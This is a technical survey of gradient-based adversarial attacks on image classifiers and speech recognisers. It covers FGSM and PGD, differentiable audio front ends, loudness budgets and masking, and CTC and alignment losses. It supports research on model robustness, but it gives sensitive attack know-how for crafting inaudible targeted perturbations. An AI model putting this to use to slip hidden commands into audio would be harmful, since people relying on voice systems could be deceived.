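# Gradient attacks from image classification applied to speech recognition: projected gradient descent, momentum and variance tuning

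## Gradient attacks on image classifiers, and how a speech recogniser differs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model makes a mistake on it. The alteration is called the perturbation and is written δ. The model receives x + δ instead of the original input x, and the two look or sound much the same to a person. The first well-known adversarial examples for deep neural networks were images. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) credits Szegedy and colleagues with a demonstration in which the image classifier AlexNet classified a photograph of a dog as an ostrich after they added a faint pattern to it.

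Random noise of that strength rarely does any harm. Attackers usually compute the pattern from the model's own gradients, which are closely related to the derivatives used to train it. Researchers have since applied the same calculations to automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, or recognisers, which turn recorded speech into text. Much of the method carries over unchanged, and it is easiest to see on images.

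### One step along the gradient

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss L(x, y), a number that is small when the model gives the correct class y a high probability. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The gradient $g = \nabla_x L(x, y)$ holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss climbs as that pixel's value goes up, and one backward pass through the network yields all of them. For a small perturbation the loss is nearly linear:

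$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + g^\top \delta$$

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attack has to make $g^\top\delta$ as large as possible. It also needs a limit on δ, since otherwise the best move would be to swap in a different picture. The commonest limit caps the change to each pixel at a budget ε. The sum $g^\top\delta$ then splits into separate products $g_i\delta_i$, and each one is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size ε and the same sign as $g_i$:

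$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) presents the sign step alongside the best step under a cap on total energy, $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, which is the gradient scaled to length ε: $\delta = \varepsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$. For a gradient of (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1) and raises the linearised loss by 0.7, while the energy step is (0.06, −0.08) and raises it by 0.5. The sign step gains more because a square with half-width 0.1 has corners outside the circle of radius 0.1, so equal values of ε are not comparable across the two limits.

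Why should a change this small matter at all? Goodfellow and colleagues argued from the simplest possible model, a weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have average magnitude m, a perturbation whose signs match theirs moves the sum by εmn. No single input has moved by more than ε, yet the total grows with the number of inputs. Random signs mostly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. With ten thousand weights of equal size, the aligned perturbation therefore moves the sum about a hundred times as far as a random one. (A ten-second recording has far more inputs than that.)

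With ε equal to only the smallest step of an 8-bit pixel, the method changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to an example picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, a deeper model, to 89.4%.

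They took this success as evidence that networks fail because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the central assumption of this explanation. It found that a clean input and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The linear approximation is therefore good for choosing a first step, but it poorly describes how the network behaves after a full-sized step.

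### Many small steps, and a projection

The obvious repair is to take a short step, recompute the gradient at the new point, and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) did this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* and named it the basic iterative method. Many later papers call it iterative FGSM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big)$$

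The clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the legal range from 0 to 255. The step size α is smaller than ε. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and, for ε = 16, took twenty steps, four more than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the allowed box. To steer the model toward a chosen class t, they computed the loss for t and reversed the sign of the update, so that each step lowers that loss.

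They compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the classifier Inception v3. The single-step method, FGSM, halved the accuracy at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets lowered it little further until ε = 32. The iterative method benefited more from larger budgets, at least up to about ε = 48, and its finer perturbations left the picture recognisable. Another survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), cites similar figures for FGSM, with the error staying at around 63 to 69% between ε = 2 and ε = 32.

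Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same loop in more general form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a set S of allowed perturbations and treat the attack as an optimisation problem: find the δ in S with the highest loss. Written for the perturbation, the update is

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_S\big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\delta_k, y))\big)$$

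where $\Pi_S$ returns the point of S nearest to its argument. (The name says descent although the loss goes up, because the loop descends on the negative loss.) For the two usual limits the projection has a simple formula:

$$|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon:\quad \Pi(\delta)_i = \min(\varepsilon, \max(-\varepsilon, \delta_i))$$

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon:\quad \Pi(\delta) = \delta\cdot\min(1, \varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2)$$

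If a step produces δ = (0.3, −0.05) and ε is 0.1, the first projection gives (0.1, −0.05). It reduces only the coordinate that was too large, so the direction changes. The second projection gives about (0.099, −0.016), because it shrinks both coordinates by the same factor and keeps the direction. Under the energy limit, the step usually follows the normalised gradient instead of the gradient's sign.

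Mądry and colleagues also begin at a random point of S, so they can repeat the loop from different starting points. They did so 100,000 times for single images. The runs ended at many widely separated perturbations with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will typically do much better than PGD, though they say that rare points with much higher loss may exist. More steps make the attack stronger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network they had trained to resist PGD classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after one FGSM step, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty.

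Some speech papers use the name PGD loosely for a loop that starts at the clean input, which is Kurakin's method. The momentum and variance-tuned attacks keep this loop and replace only the vector whose sign it takes at each step.

### From a waveform to text

Sound reaches a recogniser as a long list of air-pressure readings, called samples. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's Whisper, which takes 16,000 samples per second. Ten seconds of speech is therefore a vector of 160,000 numbers, and any perturbation of it has the same length. Researchers often scale the samples to lie between −1 and 1. For 16-bit audio, which has 32,768 levels on either side of zero, a limit of ε = 0.001 then lets each sample move by up to about 33 levels.

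A single audio sample gives a model almost no information, because speech sounds differ in how their energy is spread over frequencies. Most recognisers therefore begin with fixed signal processing, which Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) describe stage by stage in their overview *SoK*. This processing cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames. A Fourier transform gives the strength of each frequency within a frame, a mel filter pools the frequencies into bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them, and a logarithm compresses the result. The output is a log-mel spectrogram, a picture of the sound with one column per frame. Whisper uses 80 bands and 25-millisecond frames, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds, so its spectrogram has 100 columns per second. Some older systems add a cosine transform and keep only the leading coefficients, called mel-frequency cepstral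 coefficients (MFCCs).

A spectrogram resembles an image, but an attacker cannot change one of its columns through the waveform without also changing the neighbouring columns. Each 25-millisecond frame covers 400 samples and the next one starts 160 samples later, so most samples fall into two or three frames.

An encoder, a neural network that is now usually a Transformer, converts the columns into vectors that also carry context from the rest of the recording. Whisper works on 30-second segments, turning 480,000 samples into 3,000 columns and then into 1,500 encoder vectors. The families of recogniser differ in how they turn these vectors into words.

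### Three families of recogniser

The older hybrid systems divide the work among separately built parts. As Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, an acoustic model scores the speech sounds in each frame, a lexicon lists pronunciations, and a language model rates word sequences. A hidden Markov model links the frames by treating speech as a sequence of hidden states, roughly pieces of speech sounds, each with its own probabilities of producing different frames. Deep networks later took over the acoustic scoring, but the parts remained separate. This complicates gradient attacks, because the network's gradient covers only part of the computation from sound to text. Abdullah and colleagues found little work on attacking the statistical parts.

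Systems of the second family train a single network with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The network gives every frame a probability distribution over characters plus a special blank. Merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks gives the text, so the frame labels a, a, b, blank, blank, b become "abb". Many labellings produce the same transcript, and the CTC loss sums their probabilities. Given the audio, each frame's prediction is independent of the others, which makes these models fast but limits how well they capture which words go together, so they are often used with an external language model.

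The CTC model that matters most for recent attack research is *wav2vec 2.0*, which Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) designed to take the raw waveform as input instead of a hand-made spectrogram. Seven convolutional layers turn the waveform into about 49 vectors a second, each computed from 25 milliseconds of sound, and a Transformer adds context. The researchers first trained the network on unlabelled recordings by masking parts of the signal and having it pick out the true content from decoys. They then added an output layer for characters and fine-tuned the network with CTC on transcribed speech.

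Whisper belongs to the third family, the encoder-decoder recognisers. Its decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) puts the step in one line:

$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$$

Here h is the encoder's output, c is a short prompt of control tokens (for the language and the task, for example), and $y_{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens produced so far. The decoder is a language model that is also conditioned on the audio. Each token it produces becomes input for the next prediction, so one wrong token can lead to more errors.

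A fourth design, the transducer, joins a CTC-like encoder to a network that tracks the text already produced. Tabrej and colleagues call it dominant in live, streaming products, but it appears less often in the attack literature than that would suggest. Olivier and Raj (2022) left it out of their comparison in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* because the toolkit they used offered no pretrained transducer.

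In all these systems, a final search picks the transcript. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol at each step, while beam search tracks several candidate transcripts and picks the best. Neither method is differentiable, so gradient attacks optimise the loss instead and rely on this to change the transcript.

### Who knows what, and who wants what

A white-box attack uses the gradients of the model it is tested on. Transfer is the effect that a perturbation computed from one model's gradients has on another model. The first is called the source model and the second the target model. A white-box attack can be much stronger than a transferred one. Seven steps of PGD with the network's own gradients reduced the accuracy of the hardened CIFAR-10 network above to 50.0%. When Mądry and colleagues used gradients from a second copy, trained the same way from a different starting point, accuracy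 was 64.2%. Gradients from a copy trained only on clean images had little effect, leaving accuracy at 86.0%.

Attacks also differ in their goal, whatever the attacker knows. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong transcript, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. In an example from Abdullah and colleagues, a recording contains the word "lock". Any other output would satisfy an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack might require "open". The model under attack is called the target model even when the attack is untargeted.

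With a classifier, an untargeted attack either works or it doesn't. With a transcript, "wrong" covers too much. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, point out that turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" would count, and would be of little use to anyone. Speech research therefore grades the damage by word error rate (WER):

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words in the shortest edit that turns the correct transcript into the output, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. The character error rate (CER) is the same fraction with characters in place of words. The misspelling above is an error in one word of two (a WER of 50%) but in only one character of thirteen (a CER of about 8%).

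The number of insertions has no limit, so the word error rate (WER) can exceed 100%. If a speaker says "turn left" and the recogniser writes "turn the lamp off now", one word matches, one is a substitution and three are insertions. That makes four errors over two spoken words, a WER of 200%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) reports a WER of 485.7% for one encoder-decoder model under a loud FGSM perturbation. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed 100%, so that model must have written nearly four extra words for every word spoken. An empty transcript and one of the right length with every word wrong both score exactly 100%, so WER alone cannot distinguish them.

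Word error rate (WER) can also count harmless differences as errors. Radford and colleagues warn that minor formatting differences raise the WER of transcripts that a person would accept, and their text normaliser cut the measured WER by up to half on several datasets. An attack study that does not normalise text may attribute to the perturbation formatting differences that are not errors, or errors that the recogniser also makes on clean speech. For the same reason, a WER under attack means little without the WER on clean speech.

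### How the methods reached speech

In July 2017 Cisse and colleagues reported what they described as the first successful attack on a deep speech recogniser, a CTC model based on DeepSpeech 2. In a listening test, about a hundred people distinguished 53.73% of the altered recordings from the originals, where guessing would give 50%. The untargeted attacks raised the model's error rate well above the 12% it had on unaltered recordings. The targeted attacks moved the output toward the chosen sentence only when that sentence already sounded like the original.

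Two papers followed in January 2018, and they disagreed about whether gradients could pass through the front end. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, said that the spectrogram and MFCC stages were not differentiable, so they used a genetic algorithm, which breeds noisy copies of a clip and favours those that score best for the wanted word. The attack produced the chosen label in 87% of cases. But the model they attacked was still a classifier, which only sorted one-second clips into a handful of command words.

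Carlini and Wagner differentiated through the MFCC stage and everything after it. They attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a full CTC recogniser, using 100 recordings with ten false transcripts chosen for each, and made it output every false transcript exactly. They minimised the size of the perturbation and the CTC loss together, over as many as 5,000 iterations, rather than using PGD.

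Carlini and Wagner also tried FGSM, which relies on the linear approximation. The loss for the chosen phrase at first fell faster along the sign direction than along the path to a known solution, but it then flattened out well short of success. They attributed this to the non-linear feature stage and the many recurrent steps that follow it. A single step was enough to cause untargeted errors. By 2022, Olivier and Raj were running untargeted PGD with 100 steps on seven CTC and encoder-decoder recognisers. Their objective is the image formula with a transcript in place of y.

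So the loop carries over unchanged, but the input, the loss and the measure of success differ. With audio input, the gradient has to travel back through frames and filters to single samples, and the budget has to reflect what people can hear, which is why speech papers often state it in decibels. The loss changes because y is now a sentence, with no fixed match between its letters and the moments of the recording. Success is measured by WER instead of a count of wrong labels. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants a high WER against the true transcript, while in a targeted attack, the attacker wants a WER of zero against a transcript they chose.

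## Reaching the waveform: differentiable features and limits on loudness

When training a recogniser, backpropagation can stop at the first layer with weights to adjust, because the features enter the network as data. An attacker who wants to change the audio also needs the gradient of the front end, which computes the features from the samples. Alzantot and colleagues mistakenly treated the front end as non-differentiable. The practical obstacle is software that computes the features outside the network and so returns no gradient for them.

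### Differentiating the front end

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) wrote out the derivatives one step at a time. They attacked Kaldi, a widely used hybrid recogniser, and placed its feature-extraction steps in front of the network as extra layers with fixed weights.

The first layer multiplies each sample in a frame by a fixed window value $w_n$, so its derivative is $w_n$. The Fourier transform is a sum of the windowed samples with fixed complex weights, and those weights are its derivatives. It gives each frequency k a complex number $a_k + ib_k$. The next layer takes the squared magnitude $a_k^2 + b_k^2$, with derivatives $2a_k$ and $2b_k$. (The derivative with respect to the complex number itself is not well defined, so Schönherr and colleagues treat the two parts separately.) Last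 comes the logarithm, whose derivative is one over its input. A mel filterbank only adds another weighted sum before the logarithm, with weights $M_{mk}$ that pool the frequencies k into band m. If $E_m$ is the energy in that band and N the frame length, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \log E_m}{\partial x_n} = \frac{2w_n}{E_m}\sum_k M_{mk}\,(a_k\cos\theta_{kn} - b_k\sin\theta_{kn}), \qquad \theta_{kn} = \frac{2\pi kn}{N}$$

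If a sample lies in several overlapping frames, its gradient is the sum of the contributions from each frame. Standard machine learning software does all of this automatically once the feature extraction steps are part of the network.

The division by $E_m$ affects how the attack sounds. Since $a_k$ and $b_k$ grow with the square root of the energy, a band with a hundredth of the energy responds about ten times as strongly to the same small change in a sample. Quiet bands and moments are therefore easy to alter. At zero energy the derivative would be infinite, which is one reason to set a small minimum energy before taking the logarithm.

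An attack can succeed even when part of the audio processing has no useful derivative. MP3 compression is one such case because it rounds values. To make examples that survived it, Carlini and Wagner computed the gradient as if compression left the audio unchanged. Individual gradient steps were probably wrong, but the errors averaged out over many steps, and the attack succeeded with perturbations about 15 dB louder. wav2vec 2.0 avoids the problem because its trainable front end is differentiable.

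### Why not perturb the features?

An attacker could skip the front end, perturb the features as if they were an image, and turn the result back into sound. Alzantot and colleagues proposed this for later work. However, the perturbed features may not correspond to any sound. Whisper, for example, uses overlapping frames of 400 samples. The frame before a given one covers its first 240 samples and the frame after covers its last 240, so together they cover all of it. If both neighbours are silent, the frame between them must be silent too, but a gradient step on the spectrogram can still make that one column loud.

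Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) faced this problem in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* with music genre classifiers, whose input frames overlap by half. They had to project the perturbed frames back onto the set that real signals can produce.

A spectrogram also lacks the phase, the timing of each frequency's wave within its frame, so rebuilding a waveform requires phase from another source. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) used the phase of the original recording. They attacked detectors of fake speech rather than speech recognisers, running PGD on the log power spectrum and then rebuilding a waveform. With their largest budget, the equal error rate of the biggest detector (the rate at which misses and false alarms are equally common) rose from 3.9% to 93.1%. Five listeners asked which of two clips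 matched a reference were right 48.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Attacking the features and then rebuilding the audio can therefore work, but the rebuilt audio may not have exactly the features that the attack optimised, and a budget of 5 on a log spectrum does not directly limit the change to any audio sample.

Perturbing the waveform instead of its features ensures that the result is a sound, since any list of samples within the legal range is one, and that ε limits the change to the audio itself. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*, attacked current encoder-decoder models this way, testing two sizes of Whisper and three of Speech2Text. They replaced what they called traditional "non-derivative feature processing" with a differentiable extractor that computes 80 log filterbank values per frame, so gradients could pass through it to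 the samples. Their momentum, variance tuning and mask that confines the gradient to speech all rely on gradients computed through this extractor.

Gao and colleagues expected attacks on the waveform to transfer better between recognisers. This is plausible because every recogniser accepts a waveform, while perturbed features can be used only with models that take the same features. But they report no comparison with an attack on the features, so their experiments don't test this expectation.

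The attack now works on about as many values as it would for an image. Ten seconds of audio has 160,000, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528. But the audio budgets are much smaller relative to the range of values. Kurakin and colleagues' ε of 16 is about 6% of a pixel's range. The smaller of Gao and colleagues' two budgets, 0.002 on samples that run from −1 to 1, is 0.1% of the range.

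### From decibels to ε

A limit of 0.002 means little until one knows how loud the speech is. Speech papers therefore usually give the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{rms}(x)}{\mathrm{rms}(\delta)}$$

The root mean square (RMS) is the square root of the average squared sample. At 20 dB, the speech has ten times the perturbation's RMS level and a hundred times its energy.

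For a limit on total energy the conversion is exact. Olivier and Raj, in their 2022 comparison of seven recognisers, set $\varepsilon = \|x\|_2/10^{\mathrm{SNR}/20}$ for each recording. (Their printed definition of SNR has the factor 20 inside the logarithm, evidently a slip, because the conversion is right.) A cap on each sample needs one more step. The RMS level of δ cannot exceed ε, and it equals ε only when every sample sits at +ε or −ε. Repeated sign steps push many samples to those edges, so the worst case is a fair estimate:

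$$\mathrm{SNR} \ge 20\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{rms}(x)}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \mathrm{rms}(x)\cdot 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$$

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on fine-tuned recognisers and a defence against them, uses this formula with a limit of 27 dB. For speech with an RMS level of 0.1, ε is 0.1 divided by 22.4, or about 0.0045. Halving the RMS level halves ε, so every recording keeps an SNR of at least 27 dB.

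Gao and colleagues instead fixed ε for all recordings and reported an average SNR, as did Olivier and Raj (2022) in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, which attacks Whisper. An average doesn't show how widely SNR can vary between recordings. If every sample of the perturbation is at +ε or −ε, with ε = 0.002, a recording with an RMS level of 0.05 has an SNR of 28 dB and one with a level of 0.2 has an SNR of 40 dB.

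Both papers print the SNR they assign to each ε, so anyone can check the figures against speech at an RMS level of 0.1:

| ε | Calculated SNR at RMS 0.1 | Printed SNR | Speech RMS that the printed SNR would need | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 36.5 dB | 49 dB | 0.42 | Olivier and Raj |
| 0.002 | 34.0 dB | 35 dB | 0.11 | Gao and colleagues |
| 0.0035 | 29.1 dB | 30 dB | 0.11 | Gao and colleagues |
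| 0.005 | 26.0 dB | 38 dB | 0.40 | Olivier and Raj |

Gao and colleagues' figures fit a plausible RMS speech level of 0.11. Olivier and Raj's are about 12 dB higher than the calculation and would require an RMS level of about 0.4. That is very loud for a signal whose samples cannot exceed 1, since even a pure tone at full volume reaches only 0.71. The choice of recordings is unlikely to explain the gap, since both papers took clips from the clean test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks.

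Olivier and Raj's own results suggest that the decibel figures are too high. They also ran PGD under an energy limit of 40 dB, on the same nine Whisper models and one other recogniser. On all ten, the perturbations with ε = 0.0015 raised the word error rate further than the 40 dB ones did, although the printed SNR makes them 9 dB quieter. Any perturbation at 49 dB also satisfies a limit of 40 dB with plenty to spare, so a good optimiser should do at least as well under the looser limit. The calculated 36.5 dB would remove the puzzle. It also fits another column of the same table, for an energy limit of 35 dB, where the error rates lie within seven points of those for ε = 0.0015. (The text of the paper gives that limit as 30 dB.)

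The printed numbers may come from a different way of calculating decibels. Carlini and Wagner compare the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the speech, and speech peaks are far above the RMS level. If the recordings peaked at 0.4 on average, a ratio of peaks would give 48.5 and 38 dB, almost exactly the printed numbers. This is only a guess, because Olivier and Raj define SNR by energy.

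The mismatch is large enough to reverse a comparison. Olivier and Raj's ε of 0.005 is two and a half times Gao and colleagues' 0.002, which makes their perturbation about 8 dB louder when both fill their limits. Yet the printed SNRs, 38 dB for Olivier and Raj and 35 dB for Gao and colleagues, make it look quieter. Comparing the two papers' error rates at similar printed SNRs would therefore make one attack look stronger than it is, because its limit is larger. Comparing by ε is safer, so long as the samples have the same scale and the recordings are about equally loud. Recomputing the SNR from the released audio would be better still.

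### What people hear

A correct SNR is still a poor guide to audibility. Olivier and Raj, in the comparison of seven recognisers, treat 20 dB as acceptable noise and 30 to 40 dB as roughly imperceptible, but warn that such norms do not match hearing well. An SNR averages over the whole recording, while a listener hears each moment separately. Suppose the background between two words has an RMS level of 0.001. A perturbation that changes every sample by the full ε = 0.002 is then 6 dB louder than that background, even if the SNR of the whole recording is 34 dB. The cap on each sample makes this worse, because it allows as much change in a pause as in a vowel.

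A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking, which MP3 compression uses to determine what can be discarded. Schönherr and colleagues used the MP3 model to compute hearing thresholds once for each original recording, for every frame and frequency. During the attack, they scaled the gradient at each frame and frequency by how far the perturbation was below the threshold, so it stopped growing wherever it reached the threshold. A parameter λ allowed the perturbation to exceed the thresholds by a set number of decibels.

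They measured audibility as the average amount by which the perturbation exceeded the thresholds, and this measure ranked the settings differently from the SNR. On speech, after 500 steps, the strictest setting (λ = 0) had the least audible excess, 3.05 dB against 5.49 dB for λ = 20. But λ = 20 had the higher SNR, 21.8 dB against 19.4 dB. Listeners rated the strictest setting slightly higher on average, but only its difference from λ = 40 was statistically significant. They clearly preferred any use of the thresholds to none.

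The restriction made these targeted attacks harder. The word error rate against the chosen transcript rose from 1.43% without thresholds to 64.29% with λ = 20. It fell to 36.43% when the attack first worked out where in the recording the chosen words would fit best. In a separate test, 22 people transcribed original and altered clips with nearly the same error rate (12.59% and 12.61%), and none of them could make out the hidden sentence.

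Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, put masking into the loss instead. Their target was Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser. They first found a working perturbation in the familiar way, with sign steps clipped to a shrinking ε. Then they dropped the cap on samples altogether and minimised

$$\ell_{\mathrm{net}}(f(x+\delta), y) + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{mean}_k\,\max\big(p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\big)$$

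Here y is the chosen transcript, $p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the perturbation at frequency k in decibels and $\theta_x(k)$ is the masking threshold of the original speech. The second term is zero wherever the speech masks the perturbation. The attack raised α when the recogniser produced the chosen transcript and lowered it when it did not. Starting with the masking term did not work well, because a large perturbation is hard to reduce below the thresholds while also fooling the network.

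All 1,000 attacks succeeded. When people heard a single clip and had to say whether it contained any noise, they said yes for 19% of the clean clips, 23% of the masked examples and 66% of the examples made by Carlini and Wagner's method. But when listeners heard the clean and masked versions side by side, they picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Whether the attack is imperceptible therefore depends on whether listeners can compare the clip with the original, which in practice they usually could not.

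Most later PGD and momentum attacks returned to the plain cap on samples, which is simpler because the projection is a single clipping operation. Claims about their audibility deserve more doubt. Gao and colleagues call their examples undetectable to humans and offer samples, but they report no listening test. Alzantot and colleagues tested 23 people, who gave the altered clips their original label 89% of the time. That shows that people still understood the word, which is a much weaker finding than if they had heard no noise.

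Nafez and colleagues computed two standard scores on about four hours of altered Polish speech at their 27 dB limit. The speech scored 0.97 on short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), which estimates how much a listener could understand on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored only 3.0 on perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ), which predicts how people would rate the sound, from about −0.5 to 4.5. The perturbation had about one five-hundredth of the energy of the speech, spread almost evenly over time, so it amounted to a steady hiss. Nafez and colleagues attribute the lost quality mainly to hiss in the silences between words, where it may be faintly audible. Both scores come from formulas rather than listeners, but they are consistent with the calculation for pauses. The paper's description of the perturbation as "nearly imperceptible" is somewhat generous at 27 dB.

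All the SNR limits above apply to audio files fed straight into a recogniser. When the audio is played in a room, echoes, background noise, the loudspeaker and the microphone all change it, so the finely tuned perturbation may not survive. Carlini and Wagner found that even slight random noise destroyed their examples, and that making them resist it took about 10 dB more perturbation. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) notes that their method never succeeded over the air. The success rate of Qin and colleagues' masked examples also fell from 100% to zero in simulated rooms. Examples that they optimised across many simulated rooms worked in over 60% of cases, but listeners heard noise in all of them, and the examples still did not fully work through a real loudspeaker. *Imperio* (2019) produced targeted examples against Kaldi that survived real playback, also by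 simulating varied rooms during optimisation. An attack built for playback can therefore work, but Gao and colleagues' results, like Olivier and Raj's on Whisper, are digital only and give little evidence of how those attacks would perform through a microphone.

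## The loss when the output is a transcript

Gradient attacks on image classifiers usually work on the cross-entropy loss. The classifier gives each class k a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_k$ that add up to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, and its gradient is simple:

$$L = -\log p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - [k=y]$$

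The bracket is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. If the correct class has a probability of 0.7, the gradient on its logit is −0.3, so an attack that increases the loss pushes that logit down and the others up.

A recogniser has too many possible transcripts to give each one its own logit. Whisper picks from more than 50,000 tokens at every step, which allows over $10^{46}$ transcripts of ten tokens. Each family of recogniser therefore computes a transcript's probability from the probabilities of many smaller units, and the attack has to differentiate through that calculation.

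### Summing over alignments

A CTC network outputs probabilities for each frame, but nothing tells it which frame belongs to which letter. An alignment π assigns one symbol to every frame, and its probability is the product of the frame probabilities. The CTC loss adds up all the alignments that collapse to the transcript y, a set written Π(y):

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(y)} \prod_t p_t(\pi_t), \qquad L_{\mathrm{CTC}} = -\log P(y \mid x)$$

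Take three frames, the symbols a, b and blank (written "-"), and the transcript "ab". Suppose the network outputs these probabilities:

| | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Frame 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Frame 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Five alignments collapse to "ab": aab (0.126), abb (0.126), ab- (0.063), a-b (0.168) and -ab (0.036). Their probabilities add up to 0.519, so the loss is −ln 0.519, or about 0.656.

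Now for the gradient. A small rise in $\log p_t(k)$ raises, by the same proportion, every alignment that has symbol k in frame t. What counts is therefore the share of the total 0.519 that passes through that symbol in that frame. Call this share $\gamma_t(k)$. Going back through the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{CTC}}}{\partial z_t(k)} = p_t(k) - \gamma_t(k)$$

This is the image formula with the hard label replaced by a soft one computed from the network's own alignments. In frame 1, for example, four of the five alignments have an "a". Their probabilities add up to 0.483 of the total 0.519, a share of 0.93, so the gradient on the logit for "a" is 0.7 − 0.93 = −0.23.

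| | Gradient on a | Gradient on b | Gradient on blank | Sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | −0.23 | +0.10 | +0.13 | 0.46 |
| Frame 2 | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.08 | 0.15 |
| Frame 3 | +0.10 | −0.28 | +0.18 | 0.56 |

Frame 3 gets the most gradient and frame 2 hardly any. The middle frame can be an a, a b or a blank, and the right neighbours still make "ab" of it, whereas most of the alignments need the b in frame 3. An untargeted attack should therefore make frame 3 look less like a b. (These are gradients on the network's outputs. Each output also depends on context, so the samples that change most need not lie inside frame 3.)

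Real recordings have too many alignments to list. DeepSpeech outputs 50 frames per second, so ten seconds of audio and a 100-character transcript without double letters have more than $10^{160}$ alignments. Dynamic programming avoids listing them by going through the frames in order and keeping, for each position in the transcript, the total probability of all partial alignments that have reached it. A second pass, backward from the last frame, then gives the shares γ.

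The loss sums over alignments, but a greedy decoder uses only one. Suppose an attack changes the probabilities in frame 3 to 0.1 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.5 for blank. The greedy decoder then picks a, blank, blank and outputs "a". But the alignments of "ab" still sum to 0.409, against 0.310 for "a", so a decoder that sums over alignments would still output "ab". Beam search approximates this sum. According to *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018), DeepSpeech typically uses a beam width of 500, which makes its decoding more robust, but the paper's experiments used greedy decoding. Success against a greedy decoder may therefore overstate how well an attack would work on the system as people normally run it.

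### Fixing one alignment in advance

The acoustic network in a hybrid recogniser scores each frame against the states of a hidden Markov model, so an attacker must choose a target state for every frame. Forced alignment does this by taking a recording and a text and finding the most probable sequence of states that matches the text. Developers use it to prepare training data, and attackers run it on the original audio with the text they want the recogniser to output.

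Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, attacked a small recogniser of spoken digits this way. An off-the-shelf aligner produced a target state $s_t$ for each frame, and PGD then optimised the perturbation for those targets. The natural loss for this is ordinary cross-entropy, summed over the frames:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_t(s_t)$$

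Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, used the same method. Their undefended recogniser output the digits the attacker chose with a word error rate of only 10.46%.

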